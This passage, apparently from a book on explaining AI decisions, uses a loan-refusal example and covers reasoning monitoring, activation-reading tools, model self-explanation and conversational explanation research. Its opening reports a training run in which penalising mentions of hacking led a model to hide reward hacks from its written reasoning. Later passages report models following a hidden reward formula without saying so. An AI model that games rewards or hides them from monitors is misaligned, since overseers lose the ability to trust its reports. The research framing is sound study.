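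A developer who learns from a model's written reasoning that it is taking shortcuts may be tempted to penalise the model for what it writes. Google has analysed a training run that applied this kind of pressure, in which the shortcuts were *reward hacks*, solutions that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled,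 while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. A lender could make the same mistake if it penalised its model for mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood, because the model might stop mentioning the neighbourhood but still use it.

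Written reasoning can also become less informative without a penalty if a model no longer needs to write its steps down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Findings like these have increased interest in reading a model's internal activity directly.

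### Comparing an account with internal activity

Researchers can sometimes trace how a network reached an answer and compare that with the network's own explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for mental arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the approximate total and another that found the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Both methods give the same sums, so the error could be found only by examining the model's internal activity, not by changing the numbers in the prompt.

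Such tracing takes a lot of work. A faster approach is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimises

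loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the share of variance explained, the same quantity as the R² of the linear surrogate for the loan table:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The systems they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the formula rewards a description for being true or readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries of ordinary text, and then penalise it for drifting too far in style.

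In principle, the words could become a private code between the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

In one case study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on this answer instead of the calculator's. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this.

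Another case study resembles a hint test. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random change. This is better evidence than a plausible description because it shows that the information affected the output.

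The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check claims about the text the model had read, but they had no such check for claims about its thinking. Descriptions suggesting that the model suspected a test were, however, more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the test was more realistic.

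Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help identify the causes of ordinary behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also consult a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The score below is the chance of rating a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

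| Information available to Opus 4.8 | Score on 1,294 claims about Gemma |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 as the predictor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the natural language autoencoder, with its score falling from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. They explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

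Descriptions can mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not named. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had answered correctly, on the grounds that the name appeared nowhere else.

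These results seem to conflict with earlier audits, including one in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with a natural language autoencoder were better at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because special training leaves unusual content in the activations that stands out because it is not in the prompt, while the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has. They also found that Opus could guess the cause in four of the published case studies, including the rigged calculator, from a description of the behaviour. Such guesses still need confirming, but they make the studies weaker evidence that the autoencoder's descriptions supply ideas nobody would otherwise have had.

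Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards this kind of work. Lindsey says the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also developing other ways to read activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) give a preliminary account in *Circuits Updates* of an improved "lens" that lists the concepts represented in a network's middle layers and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of its reasoning.

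### Training models to explain themselves

CHIVE's experiment records can also serve as training data, since each one gives an edit and its measured effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The questions took the form "If the prompt were changed in this way, would your behaviour change?" The larger model also acted as its own investigator, so it was not simply learning from a stronger model.

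They then tried the models on hint tests, which had not been part of the training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model answered that removing the cue would change its answer.

| Model and cue | Cue had mattered: before training | After | Cue had not mattered: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100 | 82 | 100 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99 | 83 | 99 | 53 |
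| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19 | 45 | 1 | 1 |

Before training, the small model answered yes almost regardless of the facts, and the large one nearly always answered no. Training made both better at telling the cases apart, although the large model still denied most of the cues' influence. On new CHIVE cases, both models improved substantially and came close to Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversation.

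Training the models to write full explanations, listing the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that supported each one, worked less well. On the hint tests, the large model's accuracy in attributing its answer to the cue rose from 59 to 68 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for Opus. The small model did not improve. After training, it cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84 per cent of the cases where that opinion had affected its answer and in 82 per cent of those where it had not, so it had learned to give this reason without learning when it was true.

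The trained explanations were also confident and specific, but the counterfactuals they cited were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest models but misled the strongest, which predicted better from the conversation alone. A 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped with prediction, but it concerned classifications of structured data, such as a loan application. CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, so a loan applicant's question may be an easier case. Training a model to sound like an investigator is still risky, because an applicant who reads "with a clean payment record, your chance of approval rises to 90 per cent" will assume that someone has run the test.

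Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. The correct answers in the training data describe the original model, so a model that has changed is answering questions about how it behaved before training. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for departing from its original responses to ordinary prompts. This kept its behaviour almost unchanged but did not make its predictions more accurate.

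### Privileged access or inference

People tend to trust a model's account of itself because they assume it has *privileged access*, meaning that it can use information about its internal state that an outside observer does not have. The model may instead infer a likely reason from the conversation, as anyone else could.

The design of language models does not rule out privileged access. When a model writes new text, it can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, as Opus 4.6 did when it reported the answer it had worked out. Experiments also suggest that models can use this ability to report on themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations, and the model could sometimes report what it was. The prompt gave no clue to the concept, so an outside reader could not have inferred it. Anthropic's *Transformer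 Circuits Thread* summarises the work as evidence that language models can introspect.

The usual test of a model's explanations of its behaviour compares the model with an equally well-informed outsider. Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's behaviour from the same data. If the first has privileged access to itself, it should predict better. Felix Binder and colleagues, whose 2024 paper *Looking Inward* argues that models can learn about themselves by introspection, found no such advantage in hint tests. Li and colleagues found one in 2026, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models on a wider range of behaviour, with 23,944 training examples for each, and the outsider predicted as well as the model itself, whichever model was the outsider. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile,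 or that a model has to learn its general habits from the data before privileged access can help, which takes longer when the behaviour is more varied.

The null result does not prove that models lack privileged access, but the other evidence also suggests that they lack it when giving the explanations people usually request. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition, which anyone would have guessed. The untrained Qwen models gave almost the same answer about a cue whether or not it had influenced them.

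The experiments with inserted concepts are compatible with this. To report a concept, a model only has to detect what is in its activations, but explaining a decision requires information about what would have happened if something had been different. The results with the natural language autoencoder suggest that the activations may not encode this information in a readable form. A model could therefore detect that "missed payment" was active while it wrote the refusal and still be wrong to give it as the reason.

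An inferred explanation can be correct. Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits fairly well from the conversation alone, and a self-explanation that names the right cause is faithful no matter how the model arrived at it. But an observer who infers reasons will favour familiar ones, such as the missed payment. The lender can check the reply by deleting the missed payment from the application and rerunning the model several times, while the applicant can only ask further questions.

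## How explainer and explainee communicate

A loan applicant who distrusts the reason a chatbot gives for a refusal can ask it more questions, and one who received a letter can phone the lender. In a conversation, the explainer can find out what the applicant has misunderstood and adjust the explanation. The explainer also has to decide which of many true statements to make at each turn.

### The maxims of conversation

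Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that a good explanation follows the four maxims of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. The explanation in a refusal letter can break any of these maxims.

| Maxim | What it requires | Letter that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say what is true, or probably true | "We declined you because of your missed payment." |
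| Quantity | Be informative | "Your risk was above our limit." |
| Relation | Be relevant | "Your missed payment added 20 points to your score." |
| Manner | Be clear | "An adverse interaction between income and leverage exceeded our threshold." |

The letter about the 20 points is true, but it answers a question about the score, not the decision.

Hilton's experiments suggest that people judge an explanation's truth and relevance separately. In one scenario, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on a factory with a high cancer rate. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, they became less convinced that the factory was the cause. In another, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that this was a routine factory test, they still believed the hammer had broken the watch, but they found this explanation less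 informative and less relevant. A fault in the glass was now the natural explanation. A loan applicant may likewise reject "your debt was too high" because the debt on file belongs to someone else or because they already knew about the debt. The lender should correct the file in the first case and tell the applicant something new in the second.

Quality and quantity can conflict. Hilton followed newspaper reports on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where early explanations amounted to "something about the booster rocket". This was probably true but too vague to be useful. Reporters kept making the explanation more precise, although each step made it more likely to be wrong. The lender can avoid this trade-off because it can check a precise statement by running its model. An explainer that relies on an approximate surrogate still faces the trade-off, and may not be able to safely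 say anything more precise than "your finances were too weak".

How much information an explainee needs depends on what they already know. "Because the launch took place in cold weather" explains nothing to a person who doesn't know that rubber rings sealed the rocket's joints and that rubber stiffens in the cold. Saying too much can also mislead. Mueller and colleagues point out that explaining something a person already understands may make them think they have misunderstood it. An accountant given a paragraph on the meaning of "debt" may wonder whether the lender uses the word in a special sense.

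Small differences in wording can change the question an explanation seems to answer. Hilton cites work by Moxey and Sanford on "a few" and "few". People tend to complete "A few of the MPs went to the party because..." with a reason for going, and "Few of the MPs went..." with a reason for staying away. A letter that begins "A few applicants with your income qualify" would probably make the reader wonder what those applicants did right, while "Few applicants with your income qualify" draws attention to the refusals.

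In Hilton's account, the explainer first finds the most probable cause and then *tunes* the explanation to the question. Tuning can leave out a cause that is still worth acting on. If someone asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, the answer is the cold weather, but engineers would still want to redesign the seals. An applicant who asks why they were refused a loan when a neighbour with a low income and a missed payment got one should hear about their own high debt. That answer is correct, but a helpful loan officer would add that a normal income would also have led to approval.

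Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017, *Explainable AI*) think visual explanations should follow the maxims too. By that standard, a chart of the score's three equal Shapley values breaks the maxim of relation if it is titled "Why we declined you".

### Patterns in recorded dialogues

Grice's maxims are rules for single remarks and don't cover how a conversation proceeds. Madumal and Sonenberg derived a conversation protocol from transcripts of 398 dialogues, which came from interviews by journalists, chatbot conversations, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and US Supreme Court hearings. They labelled each part of a dialogue by its function, grouped the labels, and recorded which could follow which.

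In the resulting protocol, a dialogue begins with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute opens a smaller dialogue within the first, where one side may concede or offer a counter-argument before the explanation resumes. For example, an applicant who hears that income and debt decided the case might ask about the missed payment, then object that the debt isn't theirs. The objection could reveal an error in the lender's records, so a system that accepts questions but not objections would miss valuable information.

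The philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed a model that includes an *examination* stage to test whether the explainee has understood. Madumal and Sonenberg did not find this stage in their transcripts. The explainee usually just acknowledged the explanation, and five of the six kinds of dialogue most often ended with an explanation. Walton's model may still be the better guide for a lender, because the transcripts show what people usually do, and an applicant who says "I see" may not have understood.

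To test the protocol, Madumal and Sonenberg had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with help from what seemed to be a software agent. The agent predicted the opponent's plans, partly by tracking the opponent's eyes, and explained its predictions in a chat window. A hidden person wrote the agent's messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol, and the other five failed because participants made conversational moves in parallel that the protocol allows only in sequence. The hidden person followed the protocol, which kept half of each conversation within its rules, so the result supports the protocol less than the numbers suggest. The test also did not measure whether the players understood the agent better. In the original transcripts, people hardly ever argued with software agents, although they often argued with other people, so permitting objections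 may not be enough to encourage them.

A second collection of dialogues shows more clearly what each side contributes. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* uses 65 conversations from a video series by the magazine *Wired*, in which an expert explains one topic to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. Five annotators labelled all 1,550 turns. The table gives the percentage of each side's turns that contained a given move.

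| Move | Explainer | Explainee |
|---|---|---|
| Give an explanation | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| Test prior knowledge | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| Give feedback | 7.7 | 29.5 |
| Test understanding | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Ask for an explanation | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Signal understanding | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Signal non-understanding | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The explainees did a good deal of the explaining, often in reply to questions about what they knew. They signalled understanding more than six times as often as they signalled a lack of it. Unless they understood almost everything, an explainer who waits to hear "I don't understand" will miss many problems. The experts tested explainees' prior knowledge twice as often as they tested whether they understood the explanation.

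The experts changed their approach with the audience. Statements that gave information rose from 34 per cent of turns in conversations with children to 53 per cent with colleagues, while questions that checked knowledge or understanding became less common. Related topics took up 8 per cent of turns with children and 31 per cent with colleagues. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, and the figures describe short, edited conversations between willing participants. The experts also knew roughly how much each person was likely to know. A refused loan applicant is less relaxed than these participants, and the loan officer may know nothing about the applicant beyond what is on the form.

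### Building an explanation together

One approach treats explanation as *co-construction*, in which explainer and explainee work out together what needs explaining and how. The explanandum can change as they talk. An applicant may begin with "why was I refused?", learn that the decision was based on income and debt, and then want to know whether paying off the debt would be enough. A system that adapts only to a fixed profile, such as "customer, no technical training", would not adjust to this change.

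The approach relies on monitoring and scaffolding. *Monitoring* means watching for signs of what the other person has understood. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs working on a joint task made eight times as many errors if they could not monitor each other as pairs who could. *Scaffolding*, a term from research on how adults help children, means giving temporary support that lets someone do what they could not yet do alone. A loan officer might first ask the applicant to consider only people without a missed payment, which leaves four rows of the table instead of eight. Once the applicant sees that the lender declines only those with both a low income and a high debt, the officer can bring back the missed payment and let the applicant work out that it does not affect the decision.

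Let G[t] be what the explainer wants the explainee to understand at time t, and M[t] the explainer's estimate of what the explainee does understand. The explainer updates M[t] through monitoring and uses scaffolding to try to close the gap between M[t] and G[t]. G[t] can also change during the conversation. If the applicant turns out to be planning an appeal instead of a new application, G[t] changes from "which entry to improve" to "which entry to check for errors".

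The explainer cannot directly observe the explainee's understanding, so the explainer's estimate of it, M[t], may be wrong. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, studied how such estimates develop. Nine people each explained the board game Quarto to someone who didn't know it, without the board or pieces in front of them. The researchers interviewed the explainers before and after the explanation, using video of the conversation to prompt their memory. The explainers' assumptions were vague at first and became strong beliefs as they talked. At the start, they thought their partners knew mostly about a game's *architecture* (its parts and rules) and were mostly interested in its *relevance* (its strategy and purpose). Later they thought their partners knew about both and were interested in both.

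The explainers often stopped even though they thought their partners still had gaps in their knowledge. Better monitoring would therefore not ensure that people understand, because an explainer can notice a gap and leave it. The study covered only nine students and one game, so it is too small to establish how common this is. A loan officer with customers waiting would have even more reason to stop early. A computer program would not be under this time pressure, and there is some evidence that people are less reluctant to question a machine. In a study by Howley and colleagues, students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

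Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) develop co-construction into a programme for designing explanation systems in *Social explainable AI*. They organise it around recurring patterns of explaining, communication in small increments, the use of several channels such as speech, gesture and images, and evaluation. They cover how a system can represent the situation, the thing being explained and the person it is talking to. They also ask whether systems that adapt socially increase the risk of manipulation. This is a serious concern when the explainer works for the lender, because an explainer with an accurate picture of what an applicant believes can also tell which misunderstandings it can safely leave uncorrected.

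### Choosing what to say from what a person believes

Co-construction describes the explainer's task but doesn't specify which statement would close a given gap. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, address this by treating explanation as communication with a listener who already has beliefs. In their example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and her friend Bob asks why. "I was just in Rome" is a good explanation if Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. It is a poor one if he already knew about the trip, or knows that it rained in Rome all week.

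Like Woodward, they require an explanation to convey a relation of dependence, usually causal, and they use the listener's beliefs to decide which relation is worth conveying. They reject the view, which they trace to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, that an explanation only has to make the event less surprising.

Harding and colleagues build on work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who represent what a listener knows as the set of situations the listener cannot yet rule out. Each situation combines a causal model with particular facts. One refused applicant may know all the facts on file but not the lender's rule. Another may know the rule but wrongly believe that the file shows a modest debt. Both would ask "why was I declined?", but the first needs to hear about the rule and the second needs to see the file.

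*Bayesian teaching* turns the choice into a calculation. The explainee has several possible rules in mind and a degree of belief in each. The explainer knows the true rule, calculates how each available example would change those beliefs, and chooses the example that most increases belief in the truth. If h is a possible rule and d is an example, the explainee's belief in h after seeing d is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

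where P(h) is the belief before seeing the example and the sum runs over all the rules h′ that the explainee considers possible. The explainer chooses the d that maximises P(h* | d), where h* is the true rule.

For the loan, an example is a past applicant's faults and the lender's decision. P(d | h) is 1 if rule h gives that decision and 0 if it doesn't. Under the true rule, the lender declines anyone with both low income and high debt. Suppose applicants may also suspect either of two wrong rules.

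| Example | True rule: L and D | Suspected rule: any two faults | Suspected rule: all three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and M, approved | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| L and D, declined | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| L, D and M, declined | Fits | Fits | Fits |

An applicant might put 80 per cent of their belief in the rule "any two faults" and 20 per cent in the true rule. Learning that someone with a low income and a missed payment was approved rules out the wrong rule, so belief in the true one rises to 100 per cent. Learning that someone with a low income and a high debt was refused leaves it at 20 per cent, because the refusal fits both rules. For a second applicant, who puts the 80 per cent in "all three faults" instead, the refusal rules out the wrong rule and the approval fits both. Both facts are true, but each helps only one of the applicants.

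The applicant has all three faults, so their case fits every rule in the table. A letter that lists these faults and announces the refusal can therefore be accurate without helping the reader work out which rule applies.

An explainer who doesn't know which wrong rule the applicant suspects can ask, "Do you think we would lend to someone with a low income and a missed payment?" A person who suspects "any two faults" will say no, and one who suspects "all three faults" will say yes. The lender could instead show both examples, which together leave only the true rule, and this is easier for a small table. With a complicated model and thousands of past cases, a question that narrows down the explainee's beliefs could save a lot of reading. The experts in the *Wired* videos asked this kind of question to test what people already knew.

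The calculation works only if the explainer's list of possible rules includes what the explainee believes. Suppose the applicant suspects that the lender refuses everyone from their neighbourhood. Neither example includes any information about neighbourhoods, but a program that considered only the three rules in the table would treat the applicant as having understood. The explainer must also want to teach the truth. A lender that preferred applicants to go on believing "any two faults" could show them only true facts and still use the same formula to find the example that changed their minds least.

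### Systems that hold conversations

Most explanation software has been much less responsive than this. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, reviewed 91 publications and classified them by their concept of interaction. In the *transmission* view, the system sends one complete explanation and the designer tries to keep information from being lost. In the *dialogue* view, a single explanation is rarely enough, so the user asks for more until they have a working understanding of the model. Chromik and Butz divide dialogues into two kinds. In an *inspection* dialogue, the user changes inputs and watches the output, which is precise but leaves the user to work out what the results mean. In a *natural* dialogue, the user asks questions in ordinary language and gets simplified answers in words.

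Designers of natural dialogues need to know what people are likely to ask. A *question bank* is a list of typical questions, sorted by type, with a method for answering each. A short question bank for the loan might look like this.

| Question | What the program does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What information did you use? | Reads the applicant's file | Low income, high debt and a missed payment |
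| Why did you decline me? | Changes one entry at a time until the decision changes | With a normal income or a modest debt, we would have approved the loan |
| What if I cleared my payment record? | Reruns the model with that change | Your risk would fall to 50 per cent, and we would still decline |
| If I pay off the debt, what could lead to another refusal? | Starts from the new case and looks for changes that reverse the approval | Taking on a high debt again while your income is low |

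TalkToModel, a system for questioning a model in ordinary language, automates this step. A language model translates the user's question into a formal command, a separate program runs it on the model being explained, and the system puts the result into words. The answers therefore come from tests of the model, unlike a language model's self-explanations, which may be guesses. The translation is the weak point. If an applicant asks "would it help to earn more?" and the system reruns the model with a normal income and a modest debt, it will report an approval that is correct for that case but doesn't answer the question. If the reply restated the question it answered, as in "with a normal income and the same debt", the applicant could notice such a mistake.

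A system can also choose explanations without waiting for questions. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, tested this on 488 people recruited online. The black box was a neural network that distinguished two similar Japanese characters, which the researchers described as moon and sun symbols so that participants would not use any knowledge of Japanese. In each of five rounds, participants saw an explanation and then predicted how the network would classify 12 images. The system used their predictions as an estimate of their mental model. For example, if they did worst on images of one character that the network mistook for the other, the next explanation covered that type of mistake.

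The comparison group got randomly chosen explanations. People did better on average with the adaptive system when the explanations were prototypes, and also when it could switch between prototypes and saliency maps according to which the person found more satisfying. Adapting made no difference with saliency maps alone. Results varied widely between participants, so the advantage is uncertain. The pattern is plausible, though, because knowing what someone has misunderstood is useful only if the available explanations can correct it.

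Letting people explore a model for themselves may also help. Chromik and Butz describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of an algorithm for university admissions. Users who could change an applicant's details and see the new prediction understood the algorithm better but spent more time on it. Exploring this way might suit an applicant who has months before applying again, but not a loan officer with a few minutes per case.

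Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers still treat conversation as just a way to deliver an explanation, when timing, tone and what has already been said affect whether it works. They support this with invented scenarios based on earlier studies, not with an experiment. In one, a student makes the same algebra mistake three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation. She is confused about which term to isolate, so repeating the steps doesn't help. In terms of Bayesian teaching, the tutor keeps showing her an example that fits her wrong idea as well as the right one.

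Another of their scenarios shows a danger of using the conversation's history in an explanation. A travel assistant recommends a family-friendly park and explains that the user had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The user can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant picked them afterwards to justify it. Similarly, a lender's chatbot could tell an applicant "you mentioned that you recently changed jobs" when the model never used employment history. An explanation is likely to be more convincing the more closely it follows what a person has said, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

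### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the model to act as a teacher. They call a method *agentic* if the model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation, building a mental model of the person so that the person can build a better mental model of it. *Inspective* methods, by contrast, examine the model's internals. They also want the model to offer unrequested clarifications and to remember, for instance, that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. Without this memory, it could only guess what the user needs or cover everything at length.

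Kim and colleagues' most ambitious aim is to teach people concepts that only machines have learned. In earlier work, researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of this teaching in which the model talks with a player, finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability. They also value human understanding for its own sake, and fear that without it people will fall further behind as models improve.

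Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model, since it follows the user's interests and may never reach some important behaviour. A loan applicant could spend an hour discussing debt with a lender's language model without learning that the model also reacts to spelling mistakes. They therefore think inspective methods may be a better choice for safety-critical uses.

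The approach also depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues accept that it may not suit a model that deceives people successfully. As a partial answer, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes that the researchers could see. They present this as an idea for future research and have not tested it.

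Cooperation alone would not make a model's explanations correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do, and the hint tests on language models support this. A cooperative model that could only guess at the reasons would teach the user its guess, and teaching it well would make it easier to believe. Kim and colleagues suggest that the user and model could discover the reasons together, with the user posing hypothetical cases and the model responding to them.

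Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people who start with the same question may have different conversations, so researchers cannot easily repeat an experiment or identify what caused the result. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development, but the final test has to involve people. For example, researchers could check whether users can predict the model's behaviour on new cases, or whether a chess player's rating improves. Kim and colleagues also recommend that the model write a summary at the end, so that others can examine what the user has learned. This record would especially help a loan applicant, who may need to show a regulator the explanation the lender's system gave.

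### When people do not ask

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people often don't want to talk, although conversational systems are built on the assumption that they do. They use a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act (*instrumental* value), how it will make them feel (*hedonic* value), and whether it will improve their understanding of something they care about (*cognitive* value). Any of these values can be negative, in which case people may actively avoid the information.

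A refused applicant has a practical reason to ask for an explanation, but may still avoid an unpleasant conversation about debt. A loan officer who trusts the model sees little point in asking why it produced a score. An approved applicant has almost no reason to ask, even if the approval rests on an error that will leave them with a loan they can't afford.

People also misjudge these values. Those who overestimate their own influence may keep asking for explanations of an outcome they can't change. Others assume they already understand a system because they have used it for weeks. More explanation can therefore do harm. For example, Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a user who can't finish a task because an AI agent keeps justifying each step. They report no new data, and the research behind their framework is mostly about information in general, so it is still unknown how often people avoid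 explanations of AI systems.

Their argument conflicts with Kim and colleagues' proposal that models should volunteer explanations. One way to reconcile the two is to volunteer only what would change the person's next step. The lender's system could tell a refused applicant that repairing the payment record alone won't lead to an approval, and explain the rest only if asked. The conflict also matters for the law. When a US lender tells applicants how to request its reasons instead of stating them, those who find the subject painful, or who think they already know the answer, will probably never learn why they were refused.

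## Whether explanations let people predict the model

An applicant who has received an explanation still has to work out what the lender would decide next time. They rely on their mental model, a working picture of the system built from the letter, their dealings with other lenders and some guesswork. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) follows the design researcher Don Norman, who held that people form mental models of all kinds of systems and adjust them with each use. An explanation therefore changes a mental model that already exists, and one way to judge it is by whether the person's predictions improve.

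### Functional and structural mental models

A person with a *functional* mental model knows what a system does in different circumstances, and a person with a *structural* one also knows how it works inside. An applicant who has learned that the lender declines only people with both a low income and a high debt has a functional model and can predict all eight decisions in the loan table. The lender's developer has a structural model, because they also know how the lender's model calculates the scores behind those decisions. If the lender lowered its line to 35, the developer could work out whom it would then decline, but the applicant could not. A functional model is enough for most applicants, since they only want to know about decisions under the present rule.

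Kulesza and colleagues, who ran the experiment on song recommendations, use *soundness* for how correct an explanation is and *completeness* for how much of the model it covers. "With a modest debt we would have approved the loan" is fully sound but covers only one row besides the applicant's own. The linear surrogate with equal weights covers every row but is slightly off in each. A reader could still use it to predict most decisions, which fits Kulesza's finding that completeness mattered more than soundness.

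Even a correct explanation can lead to a wrong mental model. Suppose the lender gives the applicant the Shapley values of the score, which are 20 points for each fault. The applicant would naturally infer that repairing one fault removes 20 points and leaves a risk of 50.

| Repair | Risk the reader expects (%) | Actual risk (%) | Decision the reader expects | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
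| Normal income | 50 | 40 | Decline | Approve |
| Modest debt | 50 | 40 | Decline | Approve |
| Clean payment record | 50 | 50 | Decline | Decline |

The reader is right in one case out of three. The attributions divide the extra 20 points for low income with high debt equally between the two, so the reader expects fixing either one to remove only 10 of those points, when it removes all 20. An applicant who made this mistake would conclude that neither change was worth making on its own.

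### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who have misunderstood an explanation in this way may be sure that they have understood it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked laypeople to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena. The ratings fell after people tried to explain how these worked. This *illusion of explanatory depth* is stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One suspected cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A display of Shapley values seems likely to encourage this assumption, because it names every feature and gives each a number.

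Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion in a setting close to the loan example. Participants played private lenders on a crowdlending website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a default risk that a random forest had calculated from seven features. Colours showed the Shapley value of each entry. They could load more requests or invent their own. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 took part online without a moderator. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

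| Stage | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

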